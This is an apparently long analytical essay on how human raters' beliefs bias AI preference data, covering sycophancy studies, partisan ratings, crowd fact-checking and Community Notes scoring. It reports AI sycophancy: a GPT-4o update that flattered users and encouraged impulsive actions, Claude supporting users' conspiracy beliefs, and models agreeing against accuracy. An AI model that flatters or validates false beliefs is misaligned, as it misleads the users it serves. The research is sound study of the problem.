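Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, sampled up to 50,000 examples each from Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment and HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF is an older Anthropic dataset whose paid raters judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves. The researchers kept the examples in which the user made at least one claim. Of the examples kept, 13% in HH-RLHF, 18% in Chatbot Arena and 30% in Community Alignment included a moral or interpersonal claim.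 If the samples were all full size, that is only about 5 to 7% of everything sampled.

This differs somewhat from the share of contested questions. A user can ask about gun control without claiming anything, and some factual claims are politically charged. A claim about how to treat one's sister may matter only to the user. Stray and colleagues say that Community Alignment contains no political prompts, although it has the highest share of moral and interpersonal claims.

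People who press the thumbs buttons are rating answers to their own questions, so they probably have a stake in the answers more often than hired raters do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, describes about 50 cases in which users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of reality that Claude had supported. They told Claude things like "you've opened my eyes", and most kept believing rather than expressing regret. Such cases were very rare, but these users had no reason to press thumbs down.

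### Do raters prefer answers that agree with the user?

AI researchers call a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin in HH-RLHF, a dataset of people's choices between pairs of AI answers. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, then used the features to predict which answer the rater had chosen. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though raters also favoured truthful answers.

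Agreeing with a user who is right is no fault, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also graded whether the user's claims were valid. Their table of how the preferred answer compared with the rejected one shows a modest preference for agreement:

| | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
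| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Raters chose the more agreeable of two answers 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. In the formula for two-sided choices, a judge who picks the congruent side 59% of the time when both sides seem equally true has a congruence shift of about 0.3, less than half the shift in the studies of partisans reading headlines.

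The comparison probably understates the preference, because raters also respond to length, tone and usefulness, and because the grading was noisy. When different AI models graded the same answers, they gave the same verdict on which one agreed more, or whether the two tied, only 54 to 61% of the time.

Raters' preference for agreement also helps the truth in some cases. In HH-RLHF, preferred answers were 2.3 points more likely than rejected ones to agree when they shouldn't have, but 2.5 points less likely to challenge a user who was right. In Chatbot Arena, the figures were 2.0 and 4.1 points. If a developer trained a model to disagree more often across the board, it would also challenge more users who were right.

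The average gaps also hide large differences between kinds of claim:

| Gap in agreeableness | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Claims of little consequence | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| Claims of great consequence | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

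Raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena favoured agreement almost equally when the user made a valid factual claim. They differed most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, or when a lot depended on the claim. In those cases, Chatbot Arena voters, who were judging answers to their own questions, favoured agreement much more strongly than HH-RLHF's hired raters, who were imagining themselves as the user. We would expect this difference if only the Chatbot Arena voters had a stake in the answers.

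But the datasets also differ in their questions and models, and some of these categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons. The data don't include the raters' beliefs, either. A hired rater may choose an agreeable answer because she thinks the user would like it, even if she disagrees with it.

### Raters whose opinions are known

Stray and colleagues chose 20 American controversies about values, such as abortion, gun control and immigration, and had AI models answer questions based on Reddit posts. Each of 7,434 participants stated their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model wrote it or what instructions the model had been given. The table shows average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three kinds of answer from GPT-5.4.

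| | Participants on the conservative side | Participants on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Answer arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Answer arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

In both groups, approval was 0.27 higher for their own side's answer than for the opposing side's, or about one step on the five-point scale that participants used. In Schwalbe and colleagues' study, political fit had a similar effect on belief in headlines about Trump. Stray and colleagues chose questions about values, so their results can't show how often raters would pass over a true answer.

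Balanced answers lost only 0.06 compared with answers that took the participant's side. A developer could therefore offer them without displeasing most partisans, except on issues such as abortion, where the loss among conservatives was 26%. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin".

People can also notice a lean in their own favour. In Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Instructing a model to be neutral reduced the perceived lean, especially among Republicans, and made users more satisfied. But these participants were looking for a lean, and someone asked only which answer is better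 may not look for one.

### Chatbots that agree and chatbots that argue

In conversation, people seem much worse at noticing bias in their own favour. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Participants preferred chatbots that validated their opinions over ones that challenged them, and chose to talk to the validating ones more often. They also considered the agreeing chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased. The one-sided facts that the agreeing chatbots presented made participants' opinions more extreme, but participants enjoyed the conversations mainly because of the validation.

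People have a stake in what an AI says about their personal disputes, even when politics isn't involved. Cheng (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, describes two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read about a conflict in which most outsiders would have thought they were in the wrong, then read an AI answer that either took their side or didn't. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those whose AI agreed with them became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

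Both papers compare an AI that agrees with users to one that doesn't. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, added an ordinary assistant. They told one version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement, another to be gently agreeable, and a third to agree even if that made it less accurate. The fourth, the ordinary assistant, had no special instructions. Two hundred people each discussed three policies, including a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the four versions.

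Participants liked the accuracy-first version least. On five-point scales, they rated it 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. The accuracy-first version scored 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the version that always agreed. The two agreeable versions did no better than the ordinary one, perhaps because that version was already agreeable. In separate tests, the ordinary version matched users' stated views 72 to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

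The accuracy-first version was also better at holding to a correct answer. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, it finished with the right one 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the one that always agreed. But participants never saw that test, and they were discussing policies on which no answer is simply correct. They may have disliked how the accuracy-first version expressed disagreement rather than the disagreement itself. Naveed and Fain say their design can't separate these two explanations.

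PRISM participants rated the importance of factual and helpful answers at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, but these stated preferences correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing particular answers. This suggests that what people say they want in general is a poor guide to how they rate answers.

### When users' thumbs entered training

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

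OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, the company scores a model's answers using several reward signals, some of which measure whether answers are correct or safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

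OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the updated model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

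The trial was a weak check because it relied on users' judgments, as the new reward signal did. If users reward answers that agree with them, a model that has learned to agree will also do well in a trial that measures what users like. The expert testers did notice a problem, perhaps because the answers weren't about their own lives.

OpenAI's account is limited evidence about how much harm the thumbs data did. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company didn't publish results for a model trained without the thumbs data, or say how often users approved of false answers.

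User feedback could also lean politically if supporters of different parties prefer different chatbots. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, cite an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude, even when they were paid for accurate answers. A company that trains on its own users' ratings might therefore end up with a politically unbalanced group of raters without intending to.

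To test how an audience's political lean could affect a model, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on artificial feedback based on opinion surveys. In each pair, one model learned from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican one. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the paired models gave different answers 12 to 41% of the time, depending on the model family, and on average they differed in the expected political direction. No real audience is known to be that lopsided, and gentler training reduced the difference to 3 or 4% in the two model families tested. The questions were also mostly about opinions, so the experiment shows more about how models pick up an audience's political lean than about how false claims beat true ones.

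### A political lean in models trained on truth

A political lean in a trained model doesn't prove that its raters were partisan. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models (which score other models' answers during training) on datasets meant to teach the difference between true and false statements. These models tended to favour left-leaning statements. Existing open-source reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, had a similar lean, and the lean was greater in larger models.

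One possible cause of the lean is that the people who compiled the truthfulness datasets included more falsehoods popular on the right, such as myths about climate change, than falsehoods popular on the left. A model could then learn that right-leaning statements are usually false. If so, a dataset with equal numbers of falsehoods from each side would remove the lean.

On some factual questions, the evidence may favour what the left currently believes. A reward model that scored statements of those beliefs higher would be working as intended. But that wouldn't justify a preference for left-wing positions on questions of value, such as how much to tax the rich.

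A third possibility is that the models had already learned the association from the text they were trained on earlier. If left-leaning writing more often resembles scientific or journalistic prose, a model that learns to reward statements that sound well-sourced may also reward left-leaning ones. This would help explain why larger models lean more, since they pick up more such associations. If so, a lean should appear even after training on true and false statements unrelated to politics.

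Each of these explanations could hold even if raters had no stake in the answers, so the political lean of existing reward models is weak evidence of the politics of the people whose preferences they were trained on.

### Could expertise or instructions make raters neutral?

Court judges have political opinions, but their profession trains them to set these aside. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?*, tested whether judges can do this. The researchers gave problems about how to interpret a statute to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public, and varied details that might appeal to people with different cultural outlooks.

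In one problem, participants judged whether an officer had broken the law by alerting a family-counselling centre. When the centre supported abortion rights, 52% of egalitarian individualists and 53% of hierarchical communitarians in the public sample said yes. Kahan reports that the two groups diverged when the centre opposed abortion, with 60% of the egalitarian individualists saying yes.

Judges' and lawyers' answers didn't vary with their outlooks in this way. Law students' answers varied only modestly less than the public's. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience give people some resistance to identity-protective cognition, but only when making legal decisions. On contested social issues outside the law, judges divided by outlook just as the public did.

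The result is encouraging about expertise, but agreement among judges doesn't prove that they were right. People who become judges may have been more even-handed to begin with, although the law students' answers suggest that choosing a legal career isn't by itself a sign of even-handedness. Expertise also didn't stop the reviewers from being more likely to spot a misprint in a paper when they disliked its results.

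Lawyers have long practice in applying shared rules to cases whose outcomes they may dislike, which many raters lack. A doctor who has spent years assessing drug trials might have a similar skill when she rates answers about drugs. But Kahan and colleagues' findings give no reason to expect her to be more neutral than anyone else about gun control.

Reading a few pages of guidelines is much weaker training than studying legal reasoning full time, so if law students remain nearly as biased as the public, guidelines are unlikely to make a rater neutral. Instructions also didn't remove belief bias in the experiments described earlier, though those participants were students with no job to lose. Paid raters may do better, since a developer can check their work and payment for correct answers did reduce partisan bias.

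No published comparison of rater pools isolates the effect of the guidelines given to raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's small preference for agreement may come from how its designers chose and instructed raters. Language doesn't explain it, because the preference was just as small among English examples (0.7 points). But Community Alignment's raters also saw different questions and answer choices from those in the other datasets.

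It might be easier to change what raters are asked than to change the raters. Participants in Stray and colleagues' study approved of answers that favored their own side somewhat more than balanced ones, but rated the two almost equally fair, within about 2%. So a developer who asks raters only which answer they prefer will reward one-sided answers more than one who asks which answer is fair. On a factual question, though, a balanced answer can be wrong, and a rater who finds the true answer unwelcome may also think it unfair.

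## Does combining raters with different beliefs cancel the bias?

A developer may not be able to make its raters neutral, but it can recruit people who lean in opposite directions. Whether their biases cancel depends on how strongly the raters lean and how many lean each way.

Suppose raters compare a true answer with a false one, and they have a sensitivity to truth (d′) of 1.2 and a congruence shift (b) of 1.8. The formula for two-sided choices predicts that raters who find the true answer congruent with their beliefs will choose it 98% of the time, while the others will choose it 34% of the time. The table shows the share of all ratings that favour the true answer in different pools of raters.

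| Raters who find the truth congruent | b = 0.6 | b = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 98% |
| Half | 78% | 66% |
| A quarter | 72% | 50% |
| A fifth | 71% | 47% |
| None | 66% | 34% |

A developer doesn't need an exact balance of raters for the truth to win. At b = 0.6, the truth wins in any mix, because even raters who find it unwelcome choose it more often than not. At b = 1.8, the falsehood wins once fewer than about a quarter of the raters find the truth congruent. With the averages from Gawronski and colleagues' fourth experiment (a d′ of about 0.56 and a b of 0.80), the break-even share is about 17%, so the falsehood wins only if raters who find the truth unwelcome outnumber the others by more than roughly five to one.

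Balancing a pool doesn't make the average rating more accurate. Suppose a pool is split 80 to 20, b is 1.8, and the truth suits the larger camp in half of the comparisons. In that half, 85% of ratings favour the truth, and in the other half 47% do. The average is 66%, the same as in a balanced pool. But the balanced pool favours the truth by a modest margin in every comparison, while the lopsided one favours the falsehood in half of them. A developer benefits from balance only by combining ratings, either by having several people rate each pair of answers or by training on many similar pairs.

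### Leanings that don't cancel

If two camps of equal size lean equally strongly in opposite directions, together they favour the truth however large b is, provided d′ is above zero. If one camp leans more strongly, they still favour the truth as long as the two values of b differ by less than twice d′.

Balancing the pool can't remove a mistake that both camps make. For example, the mayor's supporters and critics might all believe that crime is rising nationwide when it is falling. If that belief makes a false answer seem truer to everyone by more than d′, raters in a balanced pool will still prefer the false answer.

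Adding more raters of the same kind makes the majority vote less accurate. The Condorcet jury theorem says that a majority vote among independent judges is more reliable than a single judge if each is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is right less than half the time. Adding raters averages out their random mistakes but not the bias they share. If every rater has a 34% chance of choosing the truth, a majority vote of three raters will choose it 26% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 only about 4% of the time.

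Asking how much truer one answer seems, instead of only which is better, gives a minority more influence. If p is the share of raters who find the truth congruent, its average lead over the falsehood is:

d′ + b × (2p − 1)

With d′ at 1.2 and b at 1.8, this is positive whenever p is above a sixth, whereas a vote count requires p to be above about a quarter. The minority's strong preference for the truth then outweighs the majority's weaker preference for the falsehood. The calculation assumes that everyone uses the rating scale the same way.

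### Balanced crowds and fact-checkers

The best-known test of a balanced pool appears in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021). Facebook gave the researchers articles that its software had picked out, many because they seemed likely to be misleading, and they used 207 of them. Three professional fact-checkers spent up to half an hour researching each article, while 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk each rated the accuracy of 20 articles from their headlines and opening lines. The researchers then averaged the ratings of equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

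The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62. When participants could see the publisher, the average rating from eight of them correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, and the average from 22 correlated at 0.66. This comparison makes the crowd look somewhat better than it is, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than a single fact-checker's rating. Still, individual participants often misjudged headlines, so combining their ratings clearly helped.

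Given one true article and one that wasn't true, a crowd of 26 would rate the true one higher 86% of the time, or about 90% of the time if the fact-checkers had agreed on every article. Larger crowds did hardly any better.

Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did. But a crowd made up only of Democrats was not significantly better than a balanced one, so including Republicans did little to reduce accuracy. Allen and colleagues also cite research on climate change, immigration and unemployment in which even politically uniform groups were more accurate than individuals, though balanced groups did better. That would make sense if b was smaller than d′ on many of those questions. These are all overall results, so they don't show how groups did on truths that conflict with their politics, where balance should matter most.

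### Opponents as fact-checkers

People with opposed leanings can also divide the work of finding mistakes. On Birdwatch, a Twitter programme that later became X's Community Notes, volunteers wrote notes on posts they thought misleading and rated each other's notes. Allen, Martel and Rand (2022), in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other*, found that volunteers were more likely to call a post misleading if its author was on the other political side, and that they rated opponents' notes as less helpful.

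The volunteers were partisan, but their complaints often had some basis. MIT Sloan reports that professional fact-checkers examined 57 of the flagged posts, and for 86% of them, at least one fact-checker agreed that the post was misleading. Agreement from a single fact-checker is a lenient standard, and the sample doesn't show what the volunteers missed. But the figure suggests that each side can catch mistakes the other would let through.

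### Scoring notes across camps

X doesn't publish a note just because most raters like it. Its system looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the core formula:

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the general level of ratings, and i(rater) is how generous a particular rater is. The two f values place the rater and the note on a line, and the system estimates them from who agrees with whom. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero. The remainder, i(note), is the note's helpfulness apart from its viewpoint, and X publishes the note if i(note) reaches 0.40.

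Suppose 98% of one camp and 34% of the other call a note helpful, and the two camps sit equally far on either side of zero. The result of a simple count would depend on how many people from each camp voted. In the formula, f(note) captures the disagreement, while i(note) reflects the midpoint, 66%, whatever the size of the camps. The scoring can therefore correct for a lopsided pool after people have voted, without asking them about their politics. The correction may be incomplete in practice, because the system also has to estimate where zero is, and a large majority can pull that estimate towards its own side.

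Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested X's software on simulated raters and notes whose true qualities they had set. When all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the software left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it left more than 40% unpublished in every condition. It did worse if raters preferred to rate notes from their own side and better if they preferred the other side's. An AI developer could avoid this problem more easily than X, since it can assign answers to paid raters instead of letting them choose what to rate.

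The simulation also showed that no helpful notes were published once about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they knew to be helpful. Paid raters have less reason to do this than political activists on X.

On X, only 8.3% of the notes written between January 2021 and January 2025 were published, after an average of 26 hours. Many of the others may not have merited publication, but *Community Notes* (2025), an analysis of participation across languages, cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation didn't win enough agreement to be published. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) recalculated the scores of notes that were published and later disappeared, and found that the scores rose most when raters with dissimilar viewpoints were left out. Those raters may have spotted real faults or voted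 for their side.

An agreement rule would cause a similar problem with AI answers. At b = 1.8, each camp prefers the answer that suits it, so a developer who kept only the comparisons on which both camps agreed would usually discard this comparison. An average that weighted the camps equally would favour the true answer, at 66%. Requiring agreement keeps a model from learning one camp's errors, but it also removes many truths that one camp resists. X's raters also judge helpfulness, and a true note can be unhelpful.

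### Voting and discussion after a debate

Combining judges might also help in AI debates. Carro and colleagues tested this with the unfamiliar scientific topics described earlier. After the experiment, they formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and counted each group's majority verdict. The members never met. In a second version, the researchers gave more weight to the votes of more confident judges.

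With weighted votes, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% afterwards (p = 0.028). Most of that rise came from the debate, since the researchers combined votes the same way both times. About 61% of individual judges were right after the debate, so combining their votes added only a few points. Weighting the votes added even less. A simple majority was right 62.5% of the time, and weighting corrected only two more of the 72 groups.

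The table sorts individual judges by their general belief about the topic, and it sorts groups by the general belief that most members held. The ranges cover the three experiments that the groups came from.

| Right after the debate | True general belief | False general belief |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judges | 67–73% | 40–48% |
| Groups, majority vote | 83% | 42% |
| Groups, weighted vote | 86% | 44% |

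Voting helped considerably when most members started with the true belief, but not at all when most started with the false one. These figures are rough because each column has only 36 groups, but they are close to what the jury theorem predicts. Under the theorem, three judges who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority 78% of the time, while three who are each right 44% of the time reach one 41% of the time.

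Group discussion didn't make judges more accurate. In one experiment, 127 judges discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. The share who were right went from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% afterwards, a difference of one person, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100.

Carro and colleagues also formed panels of AI judges with assigned beliefs. Some panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others mixed five models and gave them different demographic personas. After reading a debate, the judges discussed it over three rounds. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answers during the discussion.

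| | Correct minority gave way | Incorrect minority gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, judges who were right gave way more often than judges who were wrong, but the opposite happened in the mixed panels. The evidence for this reversal is strong with seven judges, but with three it disappears after correcting for the number of tests. Chance could also explain why correct minorities gave way more often in uniform three-judge panels.

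Discussion raised accuracy in the mixed seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%, while accuracy in the uniform panels fell from 51% to 48%. It is hard to tell what caused the difference, since the mixed panels varied both the models and the personas. They were also more accurate before the debate, perhaps because some of their models held less firmly to false beliefs. Nobody tested voting in mixed panels, so the results don't show whether mixed AI judges need to talk to each other.

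Requiring uniform panels to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%, partly because the researchers counted as wrong the 4% of panels that never agreed. Enlarging the panels helped little. When most members of a uniform panel held a false belief, a majority vote after debate was right 12% of the time with three judges and 21% with seven.

### The price of a balanced pool

A developer who wants to balance a pool of raters has to know what they believe, either by asking them or by inferring it from their ratings. Inference avoids intrusive questions but needs a lot of data. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) rebuilt X's model from 213 million ratings and left out anyone who had rated fewer than ten notes. The model also places people with few ratings close to the neutral point, whatever their views, so a developer whose raters each judge a handful of answers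 would learn little about their beliefs.

Combining raters with different beliefs also requires choosing which divisions to account for. X's system places raters on a single line that corresponds roughly to left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second division, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream press. To check whether this division only reflected the topics of the notes, they estimated raters' positions without notes on COVID-19 or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict how the same people rated the excluded notes. The second division improved the predictions more than the first did, but the test couldn't confirm that it measured institutional trust.

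Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement along the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most, some of which may have been poor notes. Even so, a developer who balanced Democrats and Republicans could end up with raters who mostly trust, or mostly distrust, official sources, and their shared leaning would affect answers about vaccines. Balancing every division soon becomes impractical, since five two-way divisions make 32 groups to recruit.

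The groups may also differ greatly in size. Allen and colleagues note that the two American parties are about equally large, and warn that elsewhere a majority could certify falsehoods about a minority. Giving each group equal weight would help, but the verdict would then depend heavily on a few people from the smaller group.

On some questions, one camp is right and would choose better alone than as part of a balanced pool, but a developer would already have to know most of the answers to pick the right camp for each question. If doctors and vaccine sceptics rated answers about vaccine safety, and both had a d′ of 1.2 and a b of 1.8, the doctors alone would choose a true, reassuring answer 98% of the time, while a balanced pool would choose it 66% of the time. But a true report of a rare side effect might be incongruent for the doctors, in which case they alone would choose it only 34% of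 the time.

Another option could be to look for knowledgeable raters within each camp. If raters' ability to tell true claims from false ones (d′) rose from 1.2 to 1.8 and their bias (b) stayed at 1.8, a balanced pool's support for the truth would rise from 66% to 75%. Allen and colleagues found that a politically balanced crowd needed about half as many people to match the fact-checkers' agreement with one another when it included only people with above-average political knowledge.
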